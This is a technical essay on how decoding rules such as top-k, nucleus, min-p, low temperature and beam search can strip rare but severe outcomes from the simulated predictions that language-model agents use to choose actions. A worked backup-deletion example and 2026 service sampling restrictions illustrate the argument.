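# Truncated decoding and the neglect of unlikely consequences by language-model agents

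## How does a language-model agent predict what its actions will do?

A language-model agent is an AI system in which a language model decides what to do and other software carries out the decisions. Such agents browse websites, edit code and manage files. Before acting, an agent may try to predict the consequences. In many recent designs, a language model also makes this prediction by generating a short account of what would happen, which the agent uses to choose its action. But the usual procedures for generating text from a language model favour probable wording and suppress improbable wording. An unlikely but very severe harm might therefore never appear in the accounts, and the agent would take a risk that it would have declined if the harm had appeared.

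### From probabilities to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In the textbook's simplified example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them have a tiny probability at any given point.

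Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's next-token distributions into text. It picks one token, appends it, gets a new distribution for the longer text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. The simplest version draws each token at random with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Developers rarely use it unchanged because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. The common decoding rules therefore shift probability towards the likely tokens or exclude the unlikely ones.

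A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with a similar request about gravity. Developers correct this with post-training. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or other models preferred one, then on problems, such as those in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This training changes the next-token distribution. In a base model, the probability of a continuation is a forecast of what text would come next in documents like those it was trained on. After post-training, the probability also reflects which responses were preferred or rewarded. Agents nearly always run on post-trained models.

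Such a model becomes an agent through a technically small addition, a surrounding program that executes commands in the text the model generates, such as a web search or a line for a computer's terminal. In ReAct, a popular design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the model generates some reasoning and then a command. The program runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

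### Propose, simulate, score

Nothing in that cycle requires a prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field, observe that many agents remain largely reactive: they go straight from what they observe to the next action. The trouble with this shows up when the damage comes later than the action. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives the case of a coding agent that writes a change to a database. The change is valid and does what the user wanted, but it also removes a constraint that other services rely on, and those services break a step or two later. To avoid this the agent needs a forward model, something that predicts the state an action will lead to. (Madapathi's own experiments use small artificial systems and no language models, but the example carries over.)

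One could also try the action and undo it if it goes wrong. Search programs for board games do the equivalent all the time. On the live web it often isn't possible, as Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, point out, since an agent can't reliably take back an order or a change to someone's privacy settings. Their system, WebDreamer, replaces the trial with a description of the trial. It is probably the clearest worked example of the loop that Li and colleagues label propose, simulate, score, and it runs like this:

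1. *Propose.* A language model suggests several actions that the agent could take on the current web page. A second prompt weeds out those that are plainly irrelevant to the task.
2. *Simulate.* For each remaining action, a language model receives a screenshot and the action, and generates a description of how the page would change. It can go on to suggest a follow-up action and describe the effect of that as well, though the experiments mostly look just one step ahead.
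3. *Score.* A language model reads each description and rates it as task complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The action's score is the average over several simulations and ratings.
4. The agent executes the action with the highest score, looks at the page that really results, and starts again.

In the paper's illustration, the agent considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. It clicks "Electronics" because that action gets the highest score, 0.8.

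The scale in step 3 measures only progress on the task. Its lowest score is 0, so a simulated disaster can't score lower than a simulated dead end. A designer who cares about side effects would need a scale that extends far below 0, and even then the scorer could only penalize harms included in the description.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, put the loop in compact form. At step *t* the agent has a history $h_t$ and candidate actions $a_1, \dots, a_K$. It generates a note $n_k$ on each candidate, and a scorer then computes

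$$s_k = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t,\, a_k,\, n_k)}[r],$$

the expected rating *r*, from 1 to 9, given the history, the action and the note. The agent executes the candidate with the largest $s_k$. When the note is a prediction of what the environment will show next, the loop is WebDreamer's.

Chen and Chen compute the rating from the model's whole distribution over the nine digits, so a rating with a 3% probability gets a weight of 3%. But they generate the note with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so each action gets only one imagined future. The expectation in the formula therefore averages over ratings of that future and gives no weight to any other future.

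The note about an action's predicted result can change which action the agent prefers. In one example from a household text game, an agent running on a small Llama model stands at a bin that contains the CD it needs. Without notes, it rates taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin, which is pointless because it is already there, at 6.82. The simulation of going to the bin then describes the CD coming into view on arrival. With that note, the rating for going to the bin rises to 7.47 and overtakes the rating for taking the CD. The game's real response would have been "Nothing happens", and with that as the note, the rating for going to the bin drops to 5.04.

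The loop can also run inside the model's own reasoning instead of in a separate program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model with extra training in predicting environments works out the response to a command before issuing it. In one trace, the model predicts that changing a mail server's routing table won't help, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults that table, and chooses a different fix. Other designs use the prediction to check an action the agent has already chosen. The prompt in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) tells a second model to simulate the proposed action over several steps and warn the agent if the forecast deserves its attention; otherwise, the action goes through. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studies a third arrangement, in which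 the agent is given a simulator as a tool and decides when to use it.

Li and colleagues call the predicting component a "text world model", and many papers treat "world model" and "simulator" as synonyms. Here, the plainer term "language-model simulator" means any language model used to predict how an environment responds to an action. Li and colleagues define the component as a function that takes a state and an action and returns one text describing one next state. A less likely outcome, such as one that occurs one time in fifty, can appear only if the agent runs the simulator repeatedly with some randomness or if the text itself mentions it.

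### Simulated outcomes and stated risks

Those two ways in correspond to two kinds of text, and a lot depends on keeping them apart. Suppose an agent is thinking of running a script that clears old files off a server. A language model might generate either of these:

- "The script finishes in eleven seconds, the old log files are gone, and the nightly job starts as usual."
- "The script could delete the only backup if the backup folder matches its search pattern; the chance is perhaps 2%."

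A language-model agent can predict with a simulated outcome, describing what follows the action as if it had happened, or with a stated risk, stating that something could happen, with or without a number attached.

Simulated outcomes and stated risks convey probability differently. A simulated outcome describes one course of events without indicating how likely it was. If the model's probabilities are right and the decoding doesn't alter them, an event with a 2% chance will occur in about one in fifty simulated outcomes, so its likelihood can be estimated from its frequency across many texts. A stated risk expresses the likelihood in words. A model can be very likely to generate the sentence "there is a small chance of losing the backup" even though the loss itself is very improbable, because an experienced administrator asked about the script would nearly always say something similar.

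Gu and colleagues note that when they used GPT-4o as the simulator, it often mentioned several possible results of a click in one description, whereas the smaller model they trained for the job described only the main one.

An outcome is what happens in the world, and a continuation is text that could follow the text so far. Many continuations can describe the same outcome. For example, "The backup is gone", "it also wiped the backup folder" and an error message from the next restore attempt all describe the same loss.

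### The clean-up script

The script makes a convenient running example once it has numbers. Say that running it is worth 5 units if all goes well, because it frees some disk space. There is a 2% chance that it deletes the only backup, which would be a loss of 1,000 units. Leaving the disk alone is worth 0. The expected value of running the script, meaning the average result weighted by probability, is

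$$0.98 \times 5 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 4.9 - 20 = -15.1.$$

The agent should leave the disk alone. With these stakes, that holds whenever the chance of deletion is above 5/1,005, or just under 0.5%, so the 2% figure need not be exact. But if the deletion occurs in none of the agent's simulated outcomes, every simulation ends with some free disk space, the average is +5, and the agent runs the script.

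Accidents of this general kind do happen. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. These two news stories suggest that the example is realistic, but they don't show how often such accidents occur, and the 2% above is an invented number.

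An agent could arrive at the mistaken +5 in at least three ways. The model might correctly give the deletion a 2% probability, but the decoding might then exclude it. Or the model might give the deletion a probability far below 2%, so that even faithful decoding would rarely produce it. Or the model might be able to identify the risk, but the agent might run the script anyway because nothing in its design makes the choice depend on that risk. The three look alike from outside, since the backup is gone in each case. They need different repairs, though, because changing the decoding won't correct the model's probabilities, and correcting those won't make an agent act on a risk it already identifies.

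### The suspicion as an argument

The suspicion that gives this subject its name is about the first route, where the decoding is at fault. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Agents judge their actions by simulated outcomes.
2. Simulated outcomes are texts drawn from a language model.
3. Decoding drops improbable continuations.
4. Rare harms are improbable continuations.

Therefore the simulated outcomes by which agents judge their actions leave rare harms out.

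"Rare" here means a probability of a few per cent or less, which covers the backup.

If the argument is right, an agent that uses truncated decoding will miss the deletion however many times it simulates the script, and not just through bad luck in a single run. With decoding that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, one simulation will miss the deletion 98 times in 100, but over many simulations about 2% of the outcomes would include it, and the average score would settle near the correct value of −15.1. Before any draw, truncation would remove the continuations in which the backup disappears, so no simulation would include the deletion and the average would stay at +5.

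## Which continuations do top-k, nucleus, low-temperature and beam search discard?

Some decoding rules would remove the lost backup from every simulation. Others would only make it rarer, and the settings matter as much as the choice of rule. One next-token distribution is enough to show this. Suppose a simulator has generated the words "The clean-up script will", and the model gives the next token these probabilities:

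| Next token | succeed | finish | free | fail | delete | one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

As a simplification, assume that "delete" always continues as "delete the only backup" and that no other token leads there.

### Rules that cut tokens out

Truncation sets some tokens' probabilities to zero before sampling and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all such rules in one form. If *A* is the set of tokens that a rule keeps, then

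$$P_{\text{trunc}}(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/Z & \text{if } x \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } Z = \sum_{x \in A} P(x).$$

The rules differ only in how they choose *A*.

*Top-k sampling* keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 3, it keeps "succeed", "finish" and "free", which together hold 0.92 of the probability. It then rescales them by dividing by 0.92, which raises "succeed" from 0.62 to about 0.67, and gives "fail" and "delete" zero probability. With *k* = 5, it would keep both. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a fixed *k* is a problem because hundreds of next words are reasonable after some texts and only one or two after others. A small *k* makes the text bland where many words are reasonable, while a large *k* lets in bad candidates where few are, and rescaling then makes those candidates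 more probable than they were before.

Their own proposal was *nucleus sampling*, also known as top-p. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set that satisfies

$$\sum_{x \in A} P(x) \ge p.$$

With *p* = 0.9, "succeed" and "finish" reach only 0.82, so the rule adds "free", reaches 0.92 and stops. With *p* = 0.95 it also keeps "fail", and with *p* = 0.98 it keeps "delete" as well. The probabilities of the discarded tokens total at most 1 − *p*, so any token with a probability above 1 − *p* is always kept. Below that level, whether a token is kept depends on the total probability of the tokens ranked above it. Hewitt and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. When a document starts with "Donald", the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 excludes every other word.

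Nucleus (top-p) sampling can also discard tokens that are not rare. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which *p* is 0.5 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two add up to 0.5, so sampling excludes the third, even though the model gives it a 10% probability.

*Min-p sampling* compares each token with the most probable one. In the notation of Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, it keeps the tokens for which

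$$P(x) \ge p_{\min} \cdot \max_{u} P(u).$$

With $p_{\min}$ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.062 and only the first three tokens pass. With 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.031, which admits "fail" but not "delete". The threshold rises with the probability of the top token. If "succeed" had a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.62, the threshold at $p_{\min}$ = 0.05 would be 0.015, and "delete" would survive with the same 2%. So the more probability the model assigns to success, the more easily min-p removes a small chance of a bad outcome.

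The simplest rule of all is a *fixed threshold*, which Hewitt and colleagues call ε-sampling:

$$A = \{x : P(x) > \varepsilon\}.$$

Hewitt and colleagues mention thresholds such as 0.0003, which would keep all six tokens in the backup distribution. Only a threshold of 0.02 or more would remove "delete". A fixed threshold works poorly when the distribution is flat. After the word "The", for example, nucleus sampling with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand continuations, each with a tiny probability, and a fixed threshold would wrongly exclude many of them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore prefer η-sampling, a variant that lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out. At 0.0009, the setting they suggest for intuition, η-sampling also keeps all six tokens in the backup distribution.

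*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a rule that ranks tokens by how close their improbability is to the average for that distribution, and can exclude the most probable token. With a target of 0.9, the rule keeps the same three tokens here as nucleus sampling, but ranks "finish" ahead of "succeed".

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature works differently. It raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales:

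$$P_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y} P(y)^{1/T}}.$$

(Software does this by dividing the model's raw scores, or logits, by *T* before turning them into probabilities.) At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, so the odds of "succeed" against "delete" rise from 31:1 to 961:1. After rescaling, "delete" has a probability of 0.0004/0.4374, or about 0.09%.

At low temperature the deletion would still turn up with enough simulations, roughly once in 1,100 instead of once in 50. The difference between 1 in 1,100 and zero hardly matters for an agent that simulates each action a handful of times. It does matter to someone who can run many simulations, or who knows the temperature and can correct for it, because no number of draws recovers a token whose probability is zero. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. At *T* = 2, "delete" rises from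 2% to 7%, and the unnamed sixth token rises from 1% to about 5%.

As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. The limit is greedy decoding, which always picks "succeed" and so discards both "delete" and "finish", even though "finish" has a probability of 20%. Google Cloud's *adjust parameter values*, an older documentation page, describes a temperature of 0 this way but adds that a small amount of variation is still possible.

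| Decoding | Tokens that can still occur | Probability of "delete" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | all six | 2% |
| Top-k, *k* = 3 | succeed, finish, free | 0 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | succeed, finish, free | 0 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | succeed, finish, free, fail | 0 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.98 | all but the sixth | 2.02% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | succeed, finish, free | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | succeed, finish, free, fail | 0 |
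| Fixed threshold, 0.0003 | all six | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | all six | 0.09% |
| Temperature 2 | all six | 7% |
| Greedy | succeed | 0 |

Developers often combine temperature with truncation, and the order can change which tokens survive. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, points out that top-p and min-p usually act on probabilities that temperature has already reshaped. In the table, nucleus sampling at 0.98 kept "delete". If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, "succeed", "finish" and "free" together hold 99.3% of the probability, so the same rule discards "delete". If a temperature of 2 is applied first, even nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps it. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature never changes the ranking. Dia's method avoids the problem by choosing the surviving tokens from the raw scores before applying temperature.

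### Beam search

The rules so far look at one token at a time. Beam search looks for a whole text with a high probability. Its user picks a width *B*, and then:

1. The program extends the prompt by every possible next token and keeps the *B* most probable results.
2. It extends each of those texts by every possible next token. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
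3. From all the extensions it again keeps the *B* most probable and discards the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the texts end, and outputs the most probable finished text. (Many versions also adjust the scores for length.)

Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. With a width of 2 on the backup distribution, it keeps "succeed" and "finish" and drops "delete" at the first step. With a width of 5, it also keeps "delete" at that step. But each further token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1, so no text that starts with "delete" can have a probability above 0.02, and the many extensions of "succeed" and "finish" will probably displace it soon afterwards.

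Beam search would probably discard the deletion, but not certainly. Suppose that reports of success were spread over a hundred equally likely wordings, with a probability of 0.0062 each, while "delete" was almost always followed by "the only backup", giving that text a probability of 0.018. The most probable single text would then be the one with the deletion. Searching for the most probable text can produce strange results, and Meister and colleagues mention a machine translation experiment in which the most probable output was usually the empty string.

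Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although about 40 tails should be expected. A procedure that looks for the most probable sequence will therefore report no tails. In the same way, when a language model simulates outcomes, beam search and greedy decoding can hide quite common events as well as rare ones.

Beam search still suits some tasks, such as translation and question answering, where the input leaves little freedom in the output (*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, 2021). Truncation, low temperature, greedy decoding and beam search all favour the most probable continuations, so they can be grouped as "mode-seeking decoding".

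### Why developers cut the tail

Holtzman and colleagues showed why people had stopped sampling from a model's unmodified distribution. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 began a plausible sentence about a scientific study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Unmodified sampling produced an incoherent passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and lunch.

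The researchers compared many such texts with human writing by measuring the probability the model assigned to each one. Text from beam search and top-k sampling was more probable than human writing, while text from unmodified sampling was less probable. Each repeat of a phrase makes another repeat more likely, which accounts for the loops. The researchers attributed the nonsense to the "unreliable tail", the many odd tokens that together get more probability than they should.

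Even a thin tail of bad tokens can ruin a text. Suppose these tokens hold 1% of the probability at each step. Over 200 tokens, the maximum length of the passages in the study, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A bad token then makes the following text worse, because the model predicts every later token from text that includes it.

Hewitt and colleagues ask where the bad probability comes from. In training, a model incurs a loss of −log *P*(*x*) when the actual next token is *x*, and this grows without limit as *P*(*x*) approaches zero. A model that rules a token out and turns out to be wrong pays an enormous price, so it is safer to leave a little probability on everything. They express this as a mixture,

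$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\, Q,$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution, $P^*$ is the true one and *Q* is close to uniform over the vocabulary. They call *Q* smoothing. On this view truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing, by guessing which tokens have any probability at all under $P^*$.

The paper isolates the effect using an older kind of model that predicts each word from the previous four and has no smoothing. The model's text was locally coherent. After a uniform distribution was mixed in, the text became a string of unrelated words as soon as one stray word came up, because the resulting four-word history did not appear in the model's training data. This demonstrates the mechanism well, though the paper acknowledges that the mixture is an idealized picture of a neural network.

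Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, supply a proof. Let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution and $p^*$ the true one, and assume that the model never understates a true probability by more than a certain factor:

$$\hat p_j \ge e^{-\delta}\, p^*_j \quad \text{for every token } j.$$

If a token *i* is truly impossible, then $p^*_i = 0$ and the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1, so the model must give those tokens at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for token *i*. A rule that keeps only tokens with a model probability above $1 - e^{-\delta}$ will therefore never sample an impossible one.

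The result explains why a threshold can work, but it is much less reassuring about the thresholds people use. If the model understates no token's true probability by more than 2%, the safe threshold is 0.02, which already excludes "delete". If the model gives even one token half of its true probability, the safe threshold is 0.5, and only "succeed" is above it in the backup example. The guarantee covers only the tokens that are kept, and Finlayson and colleagues state that a threshold must also discard some tokens with a true probability above zero.

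### Noise and rare events share a tail

A truncation rule that uses only probabilities can't distinguish a token that is improbable because it is nonsense from one that is improbable because it begins the description of an unlikely event. "Delete", at 0.02, ranks just above the sixth token, at 0.01. If the sixth token is a stray fragment of another language, the best rule would cut between them, but the two probabilities don't show that the cutoff belongs there. If their probabilities were swapped, no threshold could remove the fragment and keep "delete".

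Hewitt and colleagues express the trade-off as a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the true probability that the rule discards and one for the probability that it leaves on bad tokens. They show that their η-sampling approximates the best possible rule when the weight on bad tokens dominates. That weighting is sensible for a long story or article, because an absurd word does more damage than an omitted plot turn, which readers won't miss.

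The weights should be different for predicting harm. A garbled simulation does little damage, because the agent can discard it and run another. If the simulations omit a deletion, 1,000 units are lost each time it really happens. Yet the sum of costs counts losing "delete" as 0.02 whatever the backup was worth, because it doesn't account for the size of the harm, and neither do any of the rules above.

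On the smoothing view, a decoder can remove the noise while discarding little real risk. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that smoothing might make up at most a fifth of the distribution. Spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, that is about 4 in a million for each. The token "delete", at 2%, is some 5,000 times more probable, so it can't be smoothing noise, and a rule that cuts it cuts too much. Hewitt and colleagues criticize nucleus sampling for this. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and the rule then drops good words such as "was".

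That calculation depends on the noise being spread evenly, but Finlayson and colleagues describe a source of error that wouldn't be even. A model computes its scores for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't produce every possible distribution, and some tokens get too much probability because they resemble others. In their example, some implausible tokens after "Taylor" have a higher probability than plausible ones. So a 2% token might be an error. I would trust the calculation more for a common verb in a sensible sentence than for an odd fragment, but the probability alone doesn't show whether a token is an error.

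Another problem is that the meaning of a "true" distribution of language is unclear, as Finlayson and colleagues note. They use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. Keeping every token that is possible under that distribution preserves what people write, but how often people write about scripts deleting backups may differ from how often scripts delete them.

### Do newer rules cut better?

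The trade-off would matter less if a better rule could remove the noise and keep the rest. Nguyen and others made roughly this claim for min-p, saying it gave both higher quality and more diversity than earlier samplers. Their paper introducing min-p was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original study had asked people to rate texts for quality and diversity, but it left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of all the scores collected. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality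 against plain sampling at a temperature of 3, far above what most people would use.

The original team replied with a second human study that used a different implementation, task and rating scheme. Schaeffer and colleagues read its results as showing min-p ahead only in conditions where all the samplers scored worse than elsewhere. They also ran a large comparison on grade-school mathematics problems, trying the same number of settings for each sampler, and found min-p about level with the others. When the original team objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the runs in the format it recommended, and min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

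This seems to me a convincing case against min-p having a general advantage. It is weaker evidence that min-p has no advantage at all, because each of the twelve tests used only 53 pairs of scores. Neither side measured whether a sampler keeps a 2% outcome at 2%, which is what matters here, and ratings of stories and scores on arithmetic problems don't show this.

Finlayson and colleagues built an experimental sampler that uses the model's internal structure to keep plausible tokens that fall below the threshold, and had some success in pilot studies. Dia applies truncation during training, when a reasoning model generates the practice answers it is rewarded for. Compared with sampling without truncation, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.9 points with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and by 5.2 points with a limit of 32,000, although results on programming contests got slightly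 worse at the shorter limit. Training tended to become unstable later on unless the method included an option to stop truncating. If truncation in training becomes common, switching it off afterwards may not restore all the discarded continuations, because a model gets no reward for continuations that never occur in its practice answers.

### What the services use in 2026

Developers who built on a commercial model used to set temperature and truncation themselves. Several leading services now prevent this, and the remaining controls vary by service.

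Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, lists exact limits: temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99 (and below 1) or unset, and top-k is unavailable. The restrictions tightened in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic still let developers set either temperature or top-p, though not both. By Claude Opus 4.7 non-default values of all three caused errors, according to a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

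Google deprecated the same three settings with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July 2026, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of developer documentation updates. The two models ignore any values a developer supplies, and later generations are due to reject them with an error. The policy covers all future Gemini releases, which should include Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October (Google, 2026). Google tells developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the model's instructions instead.

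A model that ignores a developer's settings may still truncate its sampling. EvoLink, a company that resells access to models, reports that Google's page for Gemini 3.6 Flash still displays default values of temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. If those values apply, top-k would keep "delete", which ranks fifth, but top-p would discard it.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, states in its Kimi K2.6 documentation that top-p is fixed at 0.95 and that temperature can't be changed either. Its *models overview* shows the same restrictions for Kimi K2.5, whereas the older Kimi K2 models had a default top-p of 1.0, which discards no tokens.

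OpenAI's GPT-5 series shows a similar pattern. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer posted an error message stating that the model supports only the default temperature of 1. According to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the developer turns reasoning off.

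A fixed temperature of 1 helps preserve rare outcomes because it rules out greedy decoding and leaves the relative probabilities of the surviving tokens unchanged. In the backup example, whether "delete" can occur then depends on the truncation setting. At 0.99, the lowest top-p that AWS lists for Claude Fable 5, "delete" keeps its 2% probability. At Moonshot's top-p of 0.95, with the same next-token distribution and a temperature of 1, it can never occur, and developers who use the service cannot change that setting. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still choose any decoding rule.

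## When does discarding tokens erase a whole outcome?

In the six-token example, all the probability of losing the backup was on the token "delete". Real text can describe the loss in many ways, sometimes only after reporting that the script finished. Truncation works on one token at a time, whatever the text is about, so its effect on an outcome depends on how the outcome is worded and where the text branches.

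### An outcome is a set of texts

Meister and colleagues describe a language model as a distribution over whole strings. As in beam search, the probability of a text *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

An outcome *O* corresponds to the set of all texts that describe it, and its probability is the sum over that set:

$$P(O) = \sum_{y \in O} p(y).$$

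*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum for the probability that a model gives a valid answer when many answers are valid.

Now let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the tokens that a truncation rule keeps at step *t*. If even one token of a text falls outside the kept set, the whole text gets probability zero. Otherwise its new probability is

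$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}.$$

Truncation makes an outcome impossible only if *every* text that describes it contains a discarded token. No $Z_t$ is larger than 1, so truncation never makes a surviving text less probable, and it can make an outcome more probable.

The gains are uneven because the product of the $Z_t$ differs from text to text. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give an example with a four-letter alphabet where the model prefers "ab" to "ba", but top-k sampling with *k* = 2 reverses the order. To fix this, they tried discarding the same tokens but rescaling only once, over all complete texts, which keeps the surviving texts in their original proportions. With Pythia, a family of small open models, this method mostly produced shorter, more repetitive and less human-like text than ordinary truncation.

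### An 8% harm that vanishes and a 0.8% harm that survives

Suppose a simulator is about to generate the result of the clean-up. One token, with a probability of 92%, begins a report of success. Sixteen others ("wipes", "erases", "destroys" and so on), with 0.5% each, begin a report that the backup is gone, so the loss has a total probability of 8%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only the success token, because its 92% already exceeds the threshold, and this reduces the probability of the loss to zero.

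Suppose instead that the simulator describes the same job step by step. The script's search pattern has a 20% chance of matching the backup folder. If it does, there is a 20% chance that no other copy exists, and then a 20% chance that the deletion bypasses the recycle bin. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 0.2³, or 0.8%. At each branch the likelier token has a probability of only 80%, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 also keeps the other token, and the probability of permanent loss stays at 0.8%.

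The harm that vanished was ten times as likely as the one that survived. The table adds two variants and two other settings.

| How the text reaches the harm | Unmodified | Nucleus 0.9 | Nucleus 0.95 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token of 8%, against 92% | 8% | 0 | 8% | 0.75% |
| Sixteen tokens of 0.5%, against 92% | 8% | 0 | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| Three branches of 20%, against 80% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
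| One token of 0.8%, against 99.2% | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.007% |

With a target of 0.95, how much of an outcome survives depends on how many wordings it has. A single token with 8% probability is kept, but if sixteen tokens share the 8%, the rule reaches its target after six of them and drops the other ten. The last two rows describe equally probable harms, one as a chain of events and the other in a single word. A simulator that narrates events can therefore keep a harm that a summarizing simulator would lose. Low temperature still makes the chain less likely, because it lowers the probability of the unlikely option at every branch.

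Whether the harm is discarded also depends on how varied the wording of success is. Suppose the harm still has its single 8% token, but reports of success can start with any of 46 tokens at 2% each. The harm's token is now the most probable, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps it and drops five of the success tokens, which raises the harm's probability to 8.9%.

These branches are simpler than real ones. If each 20% branch in the chain consisted of forty tokens at 0.5%, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep only half of them each time, and the harm would fall from 0.8% to about 0.14%. The sixteen-token case assumed that a report that begins with success never goes on to bad news. If a fifth of such reports continue with "but", and a fifth of those mention the missing backup, then 4% of the truncated simulations include the loss, even though the rule has cut all sixteen tokens that led to it directly.

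### Small losses over a long text

A simulation may run to hundreds of tokens, and truncation applies at each of them. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps at least 95% of the probability at every step. Over 200 tokens, the share of the original distribution that is certain to survive is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035,$$

or about 0.004%. The total variation distance between the original and the truncated distribution, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, is exactly 1 minus the surviving share. It could therefore be as high as 0.99996. An outcome would need a probability above that figure before this guarantee alone ensured that any of its wordings survived.

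This is a worst case because it assumes that the rule discards the full 5% at every step. A step on which one token has 99.9% loses at most 0.1%, and a clean 80/20 branch loses nothing. The actual loss depends on the text. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, and found that nucleus sampling at 0.95 kept 96% of the probability on average. Keeping 96% at each of 200 steps would still leave only about 0.03%. Mathematical solutions are more predictable. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, compared nucleus sampling at 0.98 and at 0.99 on grade-school problems. The bound would let the two settings produce different texts up to 99.4% of the time over 256 tokens, but the measured figure was 44%.

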